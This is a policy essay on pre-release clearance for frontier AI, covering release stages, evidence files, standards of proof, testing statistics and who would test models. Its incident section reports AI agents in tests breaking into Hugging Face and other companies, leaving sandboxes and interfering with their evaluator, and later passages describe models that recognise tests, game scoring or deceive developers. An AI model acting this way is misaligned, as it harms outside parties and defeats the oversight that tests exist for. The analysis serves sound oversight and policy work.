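Unlike an aircraft, which goes into service on a known day, an AI model may reach users gradually and change along the way, so a law has to specify which stages of release and which changes need clearance.

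A *fine-tune*, a round of extra training on an existing model, can use less than 1% of the original compute and still teach the model a specialised skill or weaken its refusals. If a law counted only the new compute, hardly any fine-tune would reach the threshold. SB 53 instead counts the compute from the original run plus any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning (training by reward) and other material modifications. Once a model exceeds the threshold, so does every later version, however minor the change.

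The law then needs a way to separate serious changes from trivial ones. The *Section-by-Section Summary, Great American Artificial Intelligence Act (Discussion Draft)*, from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, lists "material modification" among the defined terms in the draft that preceded the FRONTIER Act. Anthropic's test for system cards is more useful because it is based on the result of the change. Under that test, a fine-tune that makes a model better at finding software flaws would count, however little compute it took.

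A start-up may also fine-tune a model that another company has published. The start-up would probably fall below Anthropic's financial threshold, and the original developer may not know about the new version. Neither company would need clearance for the new version unless the law covered it regardless of who made it.

New software around a model can matter as much as new training. An *agent harness* is software that lets a model use tools, keep notes and work through long tasks, without changing the model's weights or training compute. Anthropic's framework calls for a system card when a developer adds "a major new capability", which should cover a powerful harness from the developer but would not cover one that a customer builds. An agency could reduce that gap by testing each model with the best harness available and retesting when harnesses improve.

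A developer can also weaken a model's safeguards without changing the model, perhaps because customers complain that it refuses too many harmless requests. Anthropic would require a system card if a company deployed a model under materially weaker safeguards than an earlier model of comparable or greater capability. Safeguards can also weaken without any decision by the developer. In June 2026, soon after Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5, Amazon researchers got past one of its safeguards. According to TechCentral, Anthropic disputed how serious the problem was and showed that less capable rival models could do the same. A clearance based on a safeguard would need to specify what happens if the safeguard stops working.

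Companies often give selected partners a new model before releasing it to everyone else. This can be sensible, for example if it gives hospitals and banks time to repair flaws before attackers can look for them. Anthropic's requirement for a system card applies only when a company deploys a model for *general* access. A model for partners would still have to appear in the company's risk report, but those reports are due only every six months, so outsiders might read about the model long after the partners started using it. A reasonable compromise would be a lighter clearance for partner access, with a limit on the number of users and a security check on each. Anthropic already proposes security requirements for third parties with privileged access that they could misuse.

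Internal deployment is the hardest case because a release rule does not apply to it. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes how the company delegates a growing share of AI development to AI systems. A model that does this work may have access to the company's code, its computers and the training of its own successor. The June framework would include internal models in the six-monthly risk reports if they were substantially riskier than the ones on sale, but it would not require a company to get approval before using a model internally.

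### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Digital Trends' *Anthropic wants everyone to take a chill pill* reported that the agents had attacked targets outside their task and tried to interfere with the system evaluating them.

The attack happened during a test, so a rule that applied only when OpenAI offered a model to customers would not have stopped it. Such a rule would not have stopped an incident at Anthropic either. Digital Trends reported that Claude broke out of a supposedly sealed environment during a cybersecurity evaluation and accessed the systems of three real companies.

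Requiring clearance before release creates a risk because clearance depends on tests. If an agency required every developer to measure hacking ability, capable models would try to hack things more often, and a required test could lead to a real attack if the test environment was not secure.

But the incidents do not prove that developers should need permission to train a model. An official could easily have approved OpenAI's test plan without foreseeing the attack. Containment rules would address the problem more directly. In *Previewing the Debate Over Frontier AI Regulation*, Lorica (2026) is generally cautious about new regulation but supports concrete security requirements for training, monitoring for unauthorised agent activity, and mandatory reports of serious incidents involving internal models. He notes that OpenAI has since described measures such as cutting off live internet access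 and adding several layers of isolation. OpenAI needed these measures because another internal model exploited a network error in September and gained limited access to the internet.

Amodei drew a broader conclusion in a September essay, warning that within six to twelve months, powerful agents pursuing the wrong goals could create lasting networks of hijacked computers and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. Amodei heads a company that builds such agents, and the July attack did far less harm than he forecasts. But the attack does show that agents can leave a test environment and work together against a real company, which would once have sounded far-fetched.

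### Amodei's November proposal

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (30 November 2026), Amodei extended his proposal to what happens inside AI companies. He outlined a law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that improves itself, and limits on the pace of the whole industry. He still thought stopping or pausing AI development was "both infeasible and undesirable".

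Companies would have to assess the risks whenever they began training a new frontier model or deployed one internally, and disclose serious incidents. Government agencies or licensed third parties would test the models. The government could then block "both commercial model releases and internal frontier training/deployments" that posed an unacceptable risk, according to *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026). Amodei wanted a well-defined administrative process for such decisions, so that officials could not make them arbitrarily or in secret.

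This scope is much wider than Anthropic had proposed before. Its June framework dealt with internal models mainly through reports. Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Pitches AI Safety Bill to Lawmakers* (2026) reported that a draft bill the company took to lawmakers in October would have let the government block the *release* of a model that posed an imminent risk of killing or injuring more than 50 people or causing more than $1 billion in damage. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research organisation, liked the November essay but pointed out that the October draft, the only federal bill the company had supported, did not include what the essay recommended. Common Dreams quotes him as saying that Anthropic now "has to be judged on the basis of its actions".

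Embedded evaluators are outside experts who work within a company and have roughly the same access as its employees. They could see a risky training run or a poorly contained test while it was happening, which an agency that receives a finished model cannot do. Anthropic has begun to work with evaluators from the nonprofit METR. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, praised the commitment but wrote that AI companies were not giving evaluators the full access they had promised, partly to protect their intellectual property. A law would have to specify what evaluators can access.

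The speed limit concerns *recursive self-improvement*, in which an AI system designs and develops its own successor without human involvement. Amodei suggested that a company wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more capable new model to improve future frontier models. A qualified agency could extend the wait considerably, according to Ekonomist's *Yapay zekada "Hız sınırı" tartışması*. This is a form of clearance for one use, so the company could presumably still sell the model or use it for other work, such as answering emails.

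Anthropic has adopted a 14-day waiting period for each model that "advances the frontier", according to *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026). It also put off the first stage of training for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Amodei called six weeks very substantial in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. A company that waits alone falls behind, which helps explain why he wants a law that would make Anthropic's American rivals wait too.

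In a LessWrong post, *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) used a forecasting model from the AI Futures Project to estimate the effect of a wait. They estimated that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, by 126 days, and that Anthropic's 14-day wait would delay it by 37. In September, Amodei had hoped that slowing down might provide an extra year or two. The estimated effect is small because researchers can keep working with the previous model, which is only slightly worse. That explanation is easy to accept, but the estimates depend on the forecasting model's assumptions about how quickly AI will speed up research, which nobody has been able to check.

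The AI Futures Project suggests a stricter rule, under which companies could use a model for AI research only after perhaps nine months had passed since it finished training. If a company sold the model in the meantime, the public would have it before the company could use it to develop its successor, and outsiders would have time to find its faults. Lorica doubts that this would reveal the important ones. Ordinary customers do not give a model access to a laboratory's research tools and training systems, so their use may not show how it behaves with that access.

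Both versions require someone to decide what counts as AI research. Lorica asks whether it would include a coding agent that improves a training pipeline, or one that runs experiments and selects the best results. The AI Futures Project thinks auditors could learn to make such judgements, although companies could exploit exceptions for safety research. It is also unclear when the waiting period would start, because a company can use an intermediate version of a model while training continues. A workable rule would have to restart the clock for each substantially better version, which again raises the problem of measuring capability.

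The fifth element goes beyond individual models. As InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026) describes it, the government could prevent training or deployment if a model's capabilities exceeded certain limits without a matching improvement in safeguards. Supporters call this "pacing". Fist and Khan's *Should we "pace" AI self-improvement?* reports that more than 1,300 employees of American AI companies had signed an open letter asking the government to help develop the tools for it. The paper recommends preparing for pacing now with measures that would do little harm if the danger turned out to be exaggerated. This seems especially wise for the fifth element, because it depends on comparing progress in capability with progress in safety, and there is no agreed unit for either.

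### Open-weight models

Nobody can recall published weights, so the agency has to get clearance for an open-weight model right the first time. Conditions on use are also less effective for these models, because anyone who runs a private copy can leave out a required safeguard, such as a filter that blocks questions about pathogens.

An agency would have to test an open-weight model without its outer safeguards, and after some hostile fine-tuning, because some users will have it in that form. The agency could reasonably allow one developer to sell access to a closed model but refuse another permission to publish the weights of an equally capable one. Hassabis would apply his rules to open and closed models alike, which is fair in that both would need to pass, but the same test would not measure the same risk for both.

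A staged release is a partial solution. The developer could sell access through its own servers for several months and publish the weights only if no serious problem appeared. This would annoy researchers who want the weights immediately, but it would give the regulator its only chance to learn from experience before the decision became permanent.

### Developers outside the United States

Hassabis's rules would apply to a model from any country, but TechCentral notes that he doesn't explain how an American body would make Chinese developers such as DeepSeek and Zhipu submit their models. Zhipu's founder, Tang Jie, seems unlikely to submit his company's latest model voluntarily. He has released it openly, and he argues that security comes from broad access rather than technological barriers.

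The United States could still make clearance a condition of access to its market. It could forbid foreign companies to sell uncleared models to American customers, and forbid American cloud companies to host them. Large businesses would mostly comply, since they have lawyers and a violation could hurt them. A Chinese developer that earned a lot of money from American customers would have a good reason to cooperate. The rule would give the government little influence over a developer that gives its weights away and earns its money elsewhere.

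Market rules cannot prevent publication abroad. People could download the weights from a foreign website and run them on their own computers, and the lack of a certificate would not deter a criminal who plans to attack a hospital. This limitation is serious because some of the worst listed risks come from the users least likely to obey the rules.

Compute thresholds are also difficult to enforce from a distance. Anyone with the weights can count a model's parameters, but the weights don't show how many tokens the developer trained it on. If the developer of the model in the earlier example reported 8 trillion tokens instead of 15 trillion, the estimate would fall to 9.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, just under Anthropic's line. An American agency could not inspect the training records. It could download the model and test its capabilities without the developer's help, but only after the model was publicly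 available.

The value of an American clearance requirement depends partly on how far foreign and open models trail the best American ones. Suppose they trail by six months, and the agency holds back a closed model that is very good at finding software flaws. An open model of similar ability may appear about six months later. Software companies could use that time to repair the flaws, so the delay would be useful. It would help less against biological weapons, because a country cannot develop and stockpile vaccines in six months.

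A domestic rule might also affect the size of the gap. InfoCom reports that President Trump has argued for lighter rules because China could catch up. The AI Futures Project replies that slowing American companies would slow Chinese ones too, since they would have weaker models to steal or *distil* (use their answers to train another model). This is plausible for a developer that depends heavily on American models, but much less so for one that makes its own advances.

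Amodei would combine domestic rules with measures to slow China's AI development. He wants to block exports of chips and chipmaking equipment, cut off remote access to data centres, and protect model weights from theft. The National's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei calls for AI guardrails and delays Claude update* (2026) reports that he asked Congress to pass three bills on chips and semiconductor equipment. Export controls can make it slower and more expensive to train a large model in China, but only an agreement with the Chinese government could reliably bring the finished model before an American regulator.

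## What a developer would have to show

No federal law requires a developer to evaluate a model's risks before release, according to the Future of Life Institute's December 2026 proposal, the *AI Threat Prevention Act*. Several other proposals would have the developer assemble a file of documents and test results. Anthropic's June framework describes this file most fully, and the FRONTIER Act would require many of the same items. Under both, the developer would publish most of the file and could release the model without waiting for a response.

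### The contents of the file

The *safety framework* describes how the company handles risk across all its covered models. Under Anthropic's proposal, the company would explain in it which tests, standards and safeguards it uses for each of the four listed risks. The company would also name the corporate officer responsible and explain how it may change the framework. Once a year it would certify to the agency that it had followed the framework, and it could face civil penalties for a material misrepresentation.

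The US House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) also requires the framework to explain how the company decides whether to deploy a model or use it internally. The company sets its own thresholds for when a capability could be catastrophic, although a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would set minimum requirements for frameworks. If the company makes a significant change to its framework, it has 30 days to publish a justification. A developer could therefore relax a threshold after an unfavorable test result, as long as the framework still met the minimum requirements and the developer justified the change afterwards. An aircraft manufacturer has much less freedom because it and the FAA agree on the method of proof before there are results.

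A *system card* covers a single model. Anthropic's version summarises the tests and their results, the model's abilities and limits, how its behaviour compared with what the company intended, and whether its release changes the company's earlier view of the risk. The FRONTIER Act calls its equivalent a transparency report. The Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) says the report is due "before or when" the company deploys the model, so outsiders might get it on the day of release, too late to object. The company would also have to issue a new report after a substantial modification. The bill's examples include publishing the weights and letting customers fine-tune the model.

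The six-monthly *risk report* would cover all the company's models together. It would set out the threat models, which are the chains of events that worry the company, such as a beginner using a model's advice to grow a dangerous virus. It would match each threat to the capabilities the company has observed and the safeguards against it, then estimate the remaining risk. Anthropic wants an outside reader to be able to follow most of the reasoning and reach a conclusion similar to that of someone with full access. That will be hard in biology, where the most informative details are often the ones a company should redact.

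The last part of the file is the security programme for the model's weights. Anthropic's proposal covers the whole development environment, including training systems, partners' access and employees who might steal from the company. The developer would hire people to attack its defences, and would tell the agency what kinds of weakness they found and its progress in fixing them. The public would see only a general description.

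The framework mentions sophisticated state actors among the likely thieves but does not specify how strong an attack the defences must withstand. Anthropic evidently thinks its own security needs work, since InfoCom reports that better protection for the company's weights was one reason for the training delay.

The developer would have to add to the file after release. Under Anthropic's proposal, a developer would have 15 days to report a critical safety incident, such as stolen weights or a model that deceives the company to get around its controls.

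These documents could still leave a regulator unsure what counts as a good result. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) criticises a policy paper that OpenAI published in June for leaving this unclear. OpenAI's paper specifies the preemption of state law much more fully than the measurement methods, the thresholds or the institutions that would carry out the assessments. A regime could not operate for long without a way to tell a pass from a failure, though it could operate without preemption.

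### Three standards of proof

If a regulator worries that a new model could help a beginner make a dangerous virus, the regulator could ask the developer to prove any of three things.

Under a *no-capability* standard, the developer has to show that the model cannot give that help. An early version of California's SB 1047 asked developers to determine that a model lacked hazardous capabilities. *Safety Cases* (2024), a report on how developers might justify releasing advanced AI, called such requirements "nebulous" because they left the underlying assumptions unclear. The standard suits open-weight models, since it does not rely on safeguards that a user can remove. But a model very good at biology will probably fail it, even if it would mostly help people develop medicines.

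Under a *safeguards* standard, the model could have dangerous knowledge, but the developer would have to show that it can keep that knowledge from people who would misuse it. The evidence would cover refusals, filters, identity checks and account monitoring. This standard suits a model that runs on the developer's own servers, and several companies already use it to justify releasing capable models.

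Under a *residual-risk* standard, a developer would have to show that the overall remaining risk is acceptable. The usual way to argue this is with a *safety case*, which *Safety Cases* defines as a structured rationale that a system is unlikely to cause significant harm if deployed in a particular setting. The setting matters because an argument that justifies offering a model to 50 hospitals may not justify offering it to everyone.

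A safety case for the virus example might depend on four claims:

- Beginners cannot get useful instructions past the filters.
- Experts learn little from the model that they could not find elsewhere.
- Nobody is likely to steal the weights.
- The company will notice and ban a customer who keeps trying.

Setting out the argument this way lets a reviewer see how the claims depend on one another, which a list of test scores would not. If the claim about theft is wrong, the evidence about filters and bans becomes almost irrelevant, because a thief could run the model without the filters and would not be subject to the bans.

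*Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) recommends safety cases partly because writing out an explicit argument is a good way to stress-test it. The nuclear power, aviation and self-driving car industries already use them. A company's safety framework describes its general policy, while a safety case applies to one system, so a developer could use a safety case to explain how it had followed the more subjective parts of its framework. But a persuasive document can still contain a false assumption. Boeing's assessment of MCAS, for example, wrongly assumed that pilots would react within seconds.

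Someone also has to decide how much risk is acceptable. Under the FRONTIER Act, a developer's safeguards are adequate if the model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the probability and size of each. Suppose a model would bring $50 billion in benefits and could contribute to a disaster costing $1 trillion. If we multiply probability by cost, the bill would allow up to a 5% chance of disaster. Doubling the benefits would raise that limit to 10%.

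The bill would accept more risk from a model with greater benefits, whereas aviation regulators do not let an airliner fail more often because it flies a profitable route. The bill's approach is reasonable in principle, since a model that finds new medicines is worth more risk than one that writes advertisements. But the estimates of risk and benefit are both guesses, and the developer, who knows most about the benefits, has an interest in overstating them. The people harmed in a disaster may also not be the ones who benefit.

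### What the proposals choose

In his June essay, Amodei wanted models to meet "high standards of safety" but did not define them. In November he wrote that the right choices could make the risks very small but never zero. This rules out requiring perfect safety but does not specify how small the risks must be.

| Proposal | Standard | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's June framework | No significant risk of catastrophe after safeguards | How large a "significant" risk is |
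| Anthropic's October draft bill | The government must show a foreseeable, imminent risk of major harm | How probable the harm must be |
| FRONTIER Act | Benefits outweigh catastrophic risk | How to measure and compare them |
| Senate draft | A duty to design products with the goal of preventing catastrophe | Most details, since there is no published text |
| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act | Participation in federal testing | What result would count as a pass |

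According to Biometric Update, the Hawley–Blumenthal bill of 2025 would create a mandatory testing programme in the Department of Energy, make deployment conditional on compliance, and impose steep daily fines on violators. A developer could comply with the programme without doing well in the tests, however. The senators wanted the tests to supply evidence for later rules, which makes sense if nobody yet knows what result should count as a pass.

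The Future of Life Institute's proposal goes further. It requires independent testing before anyone uses or deploys the systems it covers, and it bans the most dangerous ones. No safeguard would make those systems permissible, so the ban is close to a no-capability standard.

The FRONTIER Act lets private verification organisations, which the government would license, choose the tests. King, a research fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, prefers this to writing technical standards into law because the methods can change as models do. But this flexibility also means two verifiers could use different tests and reach different verdicts on similar models.

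The proposals also differ from aviation in who has the burden of proof. An aircraft manufacturer must convince the FAA, so missing evidence keeps the aircraft on the ground. Stanciuc (2026) explains in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that under Anthropic's October draft, the Commerce Department would have to convince a federal court before it could block a model. The FRONTIER Act likewise puts the burden on the Secretary of Commerce when a developer challenges an emergency order, so under both proposals a model stays available if the evidence is inconclusive.

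The government may have little past harm to cite. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) observes that none of the incidents leading laboratories recently disclosed caused more than $1 billion in damage or widespread deaths. The government's case would therefore depend on tests and forecasts, and the developer would have run many of the tests.

It is unclear whether the rules would cover automated AI research, the fourth risk in Anthropic's framework. The October draft would let the government block a model only over a biological weapon, a cyberattack or an escape from its developer's control. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that Representative Trahan was reworking the FRONTIER Act to add disclosure and audits for recursive self-improvement. Under such a rule, a developer would have to report how much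 of its research its own models do, which is easier than proving that research safe.

### How a capability test works

A tester begins with a threat model and turns it into tasks that the AI can attempt. If the worry is an attack on a company's network, the task might be to break into a simulated network. The tester then decides which tools the AI gets, how long it may work and how many times it may try.

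The tester usually wants a version of the model without its filters and refusals, because a model that refuses a question may still be able to answer it. In separate tests, skilled people try to get past the restored safeguards.

A developer would also have to compare the result with what is already publicly available. The FRONTIER Act does not count information that is publicly available in a similar form from a source "other than a foundation model". A developer could therefore defend its model by showing that a web search gives the same answer, but not by showing that a rival chatbot does. Otherwise each company could defend its model by citing an earlier one, and the standard would loosen with every release.

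In April 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government testing body, reported that Claude Mythos Preview had completed a 32-step attack on a simulated corporate network in 3 of 10 attempts. The attack ran from initial reconnaissance to taking over the whole network. The network had no active defenders, so the test did not establish that the model could do the same to a well-protected company.

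Three successes in ten attempts prove that the model can do it, but ten attempts are too few to estimate how often it would succeed. The true success rate could be anywhere from about 7% to 65%, with 95% confidence. Even the observed rate of 30% would be good enough for many attackers, because they can try again. In five independent attempts, the chance of at least one success would be 1 − 0.7⁵, or 83%.

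Biology is harder to test because the dangerous part happens in a laboratory. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) describes a randomised trial in which 153 beginners attempted laboratory tasks that together resembled the steps for making a virus from its genetic sequence. One group could use AI models and the internet, while the other could use only the internet. In the AI group, 5.2% completed the core tasks, compared with 6.6% of the internet-only group, a difference well within what chance could produce.

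That is only partly reassuring, because so few people in either group finished that the trial could not have detected a modest benefit. The AI group did somewhat better on four of the five tasks, and pooled estimates across the tasks ranged from AI slightly reducing success to more than doubling it. The models also date from mid-2025, so the trial cannot rule out risk from the much stronger ones of late 2026.

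A written test from about the same time was more worrying. On the *Virology Capabilities Test* (2025), which covers practical laboratory problems, OpenAI's o3 model scored higher than 94% of the expert virologists who took it. Both results can be correct, because knowing what went wrong with an experiment is different from helping a beginner carry it out. A regulator who used only the written test would probably call for strict safeguards, but might see no need for them after looking only at the trial.

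### How many clean trials are enough

Even if a developer's safeguards stop every dangerous request in a test, the number of trials limits what the result proves.

Let *p* be the true chance that the safeguards fail on any one request. If the trials are independent, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To find the 95% upper bound on *p*, we look for the failure rate at which such a clean record would still happen 5% of the time:

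(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) ≈ −3. For small values of *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is almost the same as −*p*, so:

*p* ≈ 3/*n*

| Trials without a failure | Highest failure rate consistent with the result |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |
| 3 million | 0.0001%, or one in a million |

The first row uses the exact formula because 3/*n* is accurate only when *n* is larger. To show a failure rate below one in a million, a developer needs about three million trials without a failure. If one trial fails, the developer needs about 4.7 million trials in total to support the same claim. If the developer fixes the fault instead, the system has changed and, strictly speaking, the count starts again.

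A developer could run three million trials if each were a short conversation. At one minute per trial, 1,000 copies of the model running in parallel would finish in about 50 hours. An aircraft manufacturer can't test this quickly when it tries to demonstrate a rate of one failure in a billion flight hours. Tests in which an AI agent works for a day are much more expensive, and no developer could realistically recruit three million beginners for a virology experiment.

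The safeguard failure rate a developer needs depends on how many people use the model. If a service receives 100 million requests a day and one in 10,000 is dangerous, it receives 10,000 dangerous requests a day. Safeguards that fail once in 1,000 times would let through ten of these a day, and safeguards that fail once in a million times would let through one every 100 days. The second rate might be tolerable if the model gave instructions for a computer virus, but it would not be if the model gave a good recipe for a pandemic.

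### Why the trials are rarely independent

The calculation assumes that each trial is drawn independently and at random from future requests. This assumption fails when an attacker keeps rewording a request and learns from each refusal.

Even an attacker who learned nothing from failed attempts would have about a 95% chance of succeeding at least once in 3,000 independent attempts against safeguards that fail once in 1,000 times. A developer would also need 3,000 trials without a failure to show that the failure rate is below one in 1,000. The developer could meet that target, and an attacker using a script to send requests automatically might still get through in an afternoon.

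An attacker who learns from earlier attempts will need fewer of them, so the effort required to break the safeguards is often a more useful measure than the failure rate. A developer could hire several skilled teams and report how many hours each took to break the safeguards, and whether its method worked on many questions or only one. That would give a regulator some idea of who could get through, but the results would apply only to the teams tested, and a more capable team might try soon after release.

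The test questions can also be too similar. Say a developer writes ten dangerous questions and has a computer rephrase each one 100 times. It now has 1,000 trials, but if the model refuses one version of a question, it will probably refuse the others as well. Statisticians correct for this with the formula

effective trials = *n* / (1 + (*m* − 1) × *r*)

where *m* is the number of trials in each group and *r* measures how alike their results are, from 0 to 1. With *m* = 100 and *r* = 0.5, the 1,000 trials are worth only about 20. The upper bound on the failure rate rises from 0.3% to roughly 15%. A file that reports only the number of trials could therefore be very misleading, and an agency should ask how the developer chose them.

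The way people use a model also changes after the test, so a sample of requests from March may not represent its use in September. The FRONTIER Act would require a new report after a substantial modification, which would help when the developer makes the change, but a customer can connect the model to new tools or give it longer tasks without telling anyone.

### How much depends on the tester

Two competent testers can publish very different numbers for the same model. METR estimates a model's *time horizon*, the length of task that it completes half the time, measured by how long the task would take a skilled person. In June 2026, METR published three estimates for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol of 11.3 hours, 71 hours and more than 270 hours. They differed because of METR's choices about how to produce the estimate.

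The largest figure is about 24 times the smallest. If a law required a full examination for models with a time horizon above 40 hours, this model would be exempt on one estimate and covered on the other two. Those two are also above 16 hours, the point beyond which METR had already warned that its tasks could not measure reliably. METR was right to publish all three figures, but a company writing its own file would be tempted to publish only the most convenient one.

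The software around the model, called a harness, can matter just as much. ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark run by the ARC Prize Foundation, is a set of unfamiliar interactive puzzles, all of which humans can solve. In *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the foundation reported two scores for the same model on the same day. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard harness and 99.9% with one that used OpenAI's own features for managing what the model keeps in view as it works.

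The standard harness is better for comparing companies because every model gets the same help. For a safety test, the higher score is usually more relevant, since attackers will use the best software they can find. ARC-AGI-3 does not test for anything dangerous, but a similar gap in a hacking test could determine whether a model appears to need strict safeguards.

A regulator could remove some of this freedom by fixing the harness, the number of attempts and the scoring method before the test. But a fixed harness soon becomes outdated, and developers may train their models to do well with it. A sensible compromise would be to require the file to include both a standard result for comparison and a result from the strongest setup the tester can build.

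### Models that recognise a test

All of this assumes that a model behaves the same way in tests as it does elsewhere. *Evaluation awareness* is a model's recognition that it is being tested. *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham et al., 2025) found that the best models could tell transcripts of tests from transcripts of ordinary use far more often than chance.

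Recognising a test seems to change how models behave. In a 2025 experiment on models that secretly break rules, OpenAI and Apollo Research, a company that studies deceptive behaviour in AI, found that models did so less often when they thought they were being tested than when they did not. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review by a large group of researchers, concluded that models had become more likely to distinguish tests from real use, and that this made testing before release harder.

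Some of these findings depend on reading a model's written reasoning, which is an imperfect record of how it reached its answer. A model may also write that a question looks like a test and then answer exactly as it otherwise would. Good results may therefore still be genuine, but they are weaker evidence than they used to be, particularly for loss of control, where the regulator wants to know what a model does when it detects no sign of being checked.

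The problem could get worse as models improve. Nat Purser of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, which supports mandatory audits, warns that more powerful models are harder to oversee and that it is harder to understand why they behave as they do (AP, *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms*, 2026).

Testers can respond by making tests more realistic, for example by including the files and interruptions of an ordinary working day. They can also study the model's internal activity for signs that it has recognised a test, or watch how it behaves in real use. Real use gives the best evidence about behaviour, but much of it arrives after the decision to release. A limited release to selected partners would provide some of it earlier.

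### Catching plain dangers

Supporters of testing can reply that a test can be useful without proving a model safe, just as a smoke alarm is useful without guaranteeing that a house will never burn down.

The statistics support them, because one success is stronger evidence than one failure. If a model completes a network attack once, it can complete that attack, and establishing this does not take three million trials. Most of the weaknesses described above make a clean result less convincing but do not affect a bad one. A model that hides its abilities in a test will look safer than it is, and so will one tested with a poor harness or too few attempts. There are exceptions, such as a model that finds a flaw in the scoring and gets credit for work it did not do, so someone should check how the model succeeded.

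This is enough to justify a rule that requires better safeguards, limited access or a delay when a test finds a serious capability. Such a rule would have applied to Mythos Preview after AISI's test, because a government has good reason to ask who will be able to use a model that can take over a simulated network. The test result does not show how much damage the model would do against real defenders, so a regulator would need more evidence to ban it entirely.

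If testing found no dangers, an agency could say only that testers with a certain level of skill, access and time had looked for particular dangers and had not found them. That would not be enough to claim that the failure rate was one in a million or that the model was as safe as an airliner.

The reply also depends on testers searching thoroughly. If a model can be released unless somebody finds a danger, a developer benefits from a short and unimaginative search. Anthropic's framework addresses this by treating insufficient time or access for the evaluator as a violation, whatever the evaluator finds. For that to work, the agency would have to specify in advance how many hours, which tools and which model versions are enough.

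## Who would test the models

The result of a safety test depends partly on what the tester stands to gain or lose. A tester who wants the developer's next contract may stop testing too early, and a government tester may lack the money or political freedom to test thoroughly. The 2026 proposals draw on four kinds of tester.

| Tester | Who pays | Nearest existing example |
|---|---|---|
| A government agency with its own staff | Taxpayers | The AI testing bodies of the United States and Britain |
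| Private evaluators that the government licenses | Developers, directly or through a shared fund | Financial auditors |
| An industry body under government oversight | Developers, through fees | FINRA, which polices US brokers |
| Security agencies | Taxpayers | Nuclear-weapons specialists who test models for the US government |

### A government agency

A government agency could employ testers the way the FAA employs engineers and test pilots. They would take no money from developers, and those with security clearances could read intelligence about what attackers are trying to do. Anthropic would like an agency to eventually be able to carry out the full evaluation, including judging a developer's safeguards, and thinks such an agency might one day replace private evaluators.

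The United States already has a small agency of this kind, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in the Department of Commerce. In 2026 the Trump administration renamed it the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). According to the Associated Press article *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, it gets $10 million a year, about one-eighth the budget of its British counterpart, AISI.

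If a tester costs $250,000 a year, including benefits and an office, CAISI's whole budget would pay for 40 testers, with nothing left for computers. Renting 1,000 AI chips for a year at $3 an hour each would cost another $26 million. At the same cost per person, the FAA's 1,300 or more certification specialists would cost at least $325 million a year. An AI agency could be much smaller, since it would examine at most a few dozen models a year and inspect no factories. But the four listed risks need different experts, so 40 people could cover each risk only thinly.

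Government pay makes hiring harder. The ordinary US federal pay scale is capped at just under $200,000 a year, and AISI has advertised its most senior research posts at about £145,000. Leading AI companies can offer several times as much, including shares.

CAISI has also had trouble keeping a director. In April 2026 the administration appointed Colin Burns and dismissed him within days. *A FINRA for AI?* (Kahn, 2026) attributes the dismissal to Burns's earlier job at Anthropic. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned after about three months, and the head of CAISI's parent institute became acting director. In October, Channel NewsAsia's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* relayed a report that three senior CAISI officials would move to the White House and answer to two of the president's advisers.

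By then CAISI had stopped publishing its reports on the safety of particular models, and in August members of Congress began asking why. Critics told the Associated Press that the White House might alter or mute findings to please the industry. Others thought that being closer to the president could bring the agency more money. Both could be right, but the public has little reason to trust a clearance if nobody outside the government can read the tester's reports.

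AISI is better equipped, with more than 100 technical staff and priority access to Britain's public AI supercomputers. It also publishes test results, including those for Mythos Preview. So a government can build a competent testing body within a few years if it is willing to pay for one. But AISI cannot legally demand a model, so it relies on developers to cooperate.

### Licensed private evaluators

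Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, have proposed *regulatory markets*. The government would set a required result, such as a maximum acceptable level of risk, and license private regulators that can show their methods achieve it. Every developer would have to hire one of these regulators. The regulators would compete for customers, while the government would inspect their work and could withdraw their licences.

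Using private regulators would let the government benefit from testing methods that it could not have invented itself. The private verification organisations in the FRONTIER Act would work in a similar way. But the government has to be able to tell a good regulator from a bad one. If the regulators were inspecting lorries, officials could compare crash rates. When the risk is an engineered pandemic, a lax regulator and a strict one might have identical safety records for years, and the lax one would probably be cheaper. Officials could get some evidence sooner by giving each regulator a model with a planted fault and seeing which of them found it.

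Anthropic's framework has the most detailed rules for private evaluators. Starting within six months of the law's enactment, each covered developer would regularly have to engage at least one. The main rules are:

- The evaluator may have no financial interest in the developer, and the individuals doing the review must be free of major conflicts of interest.
- Besides its unredacted risk report and access to its most capable models, the developer must provide unredacted system cards and reasonable answers to relevant questions.
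- The evaluator must keep trade secrets and security information confidential but may otherwise generally publish what it likes, including complaints about how the developer behaved during the review.

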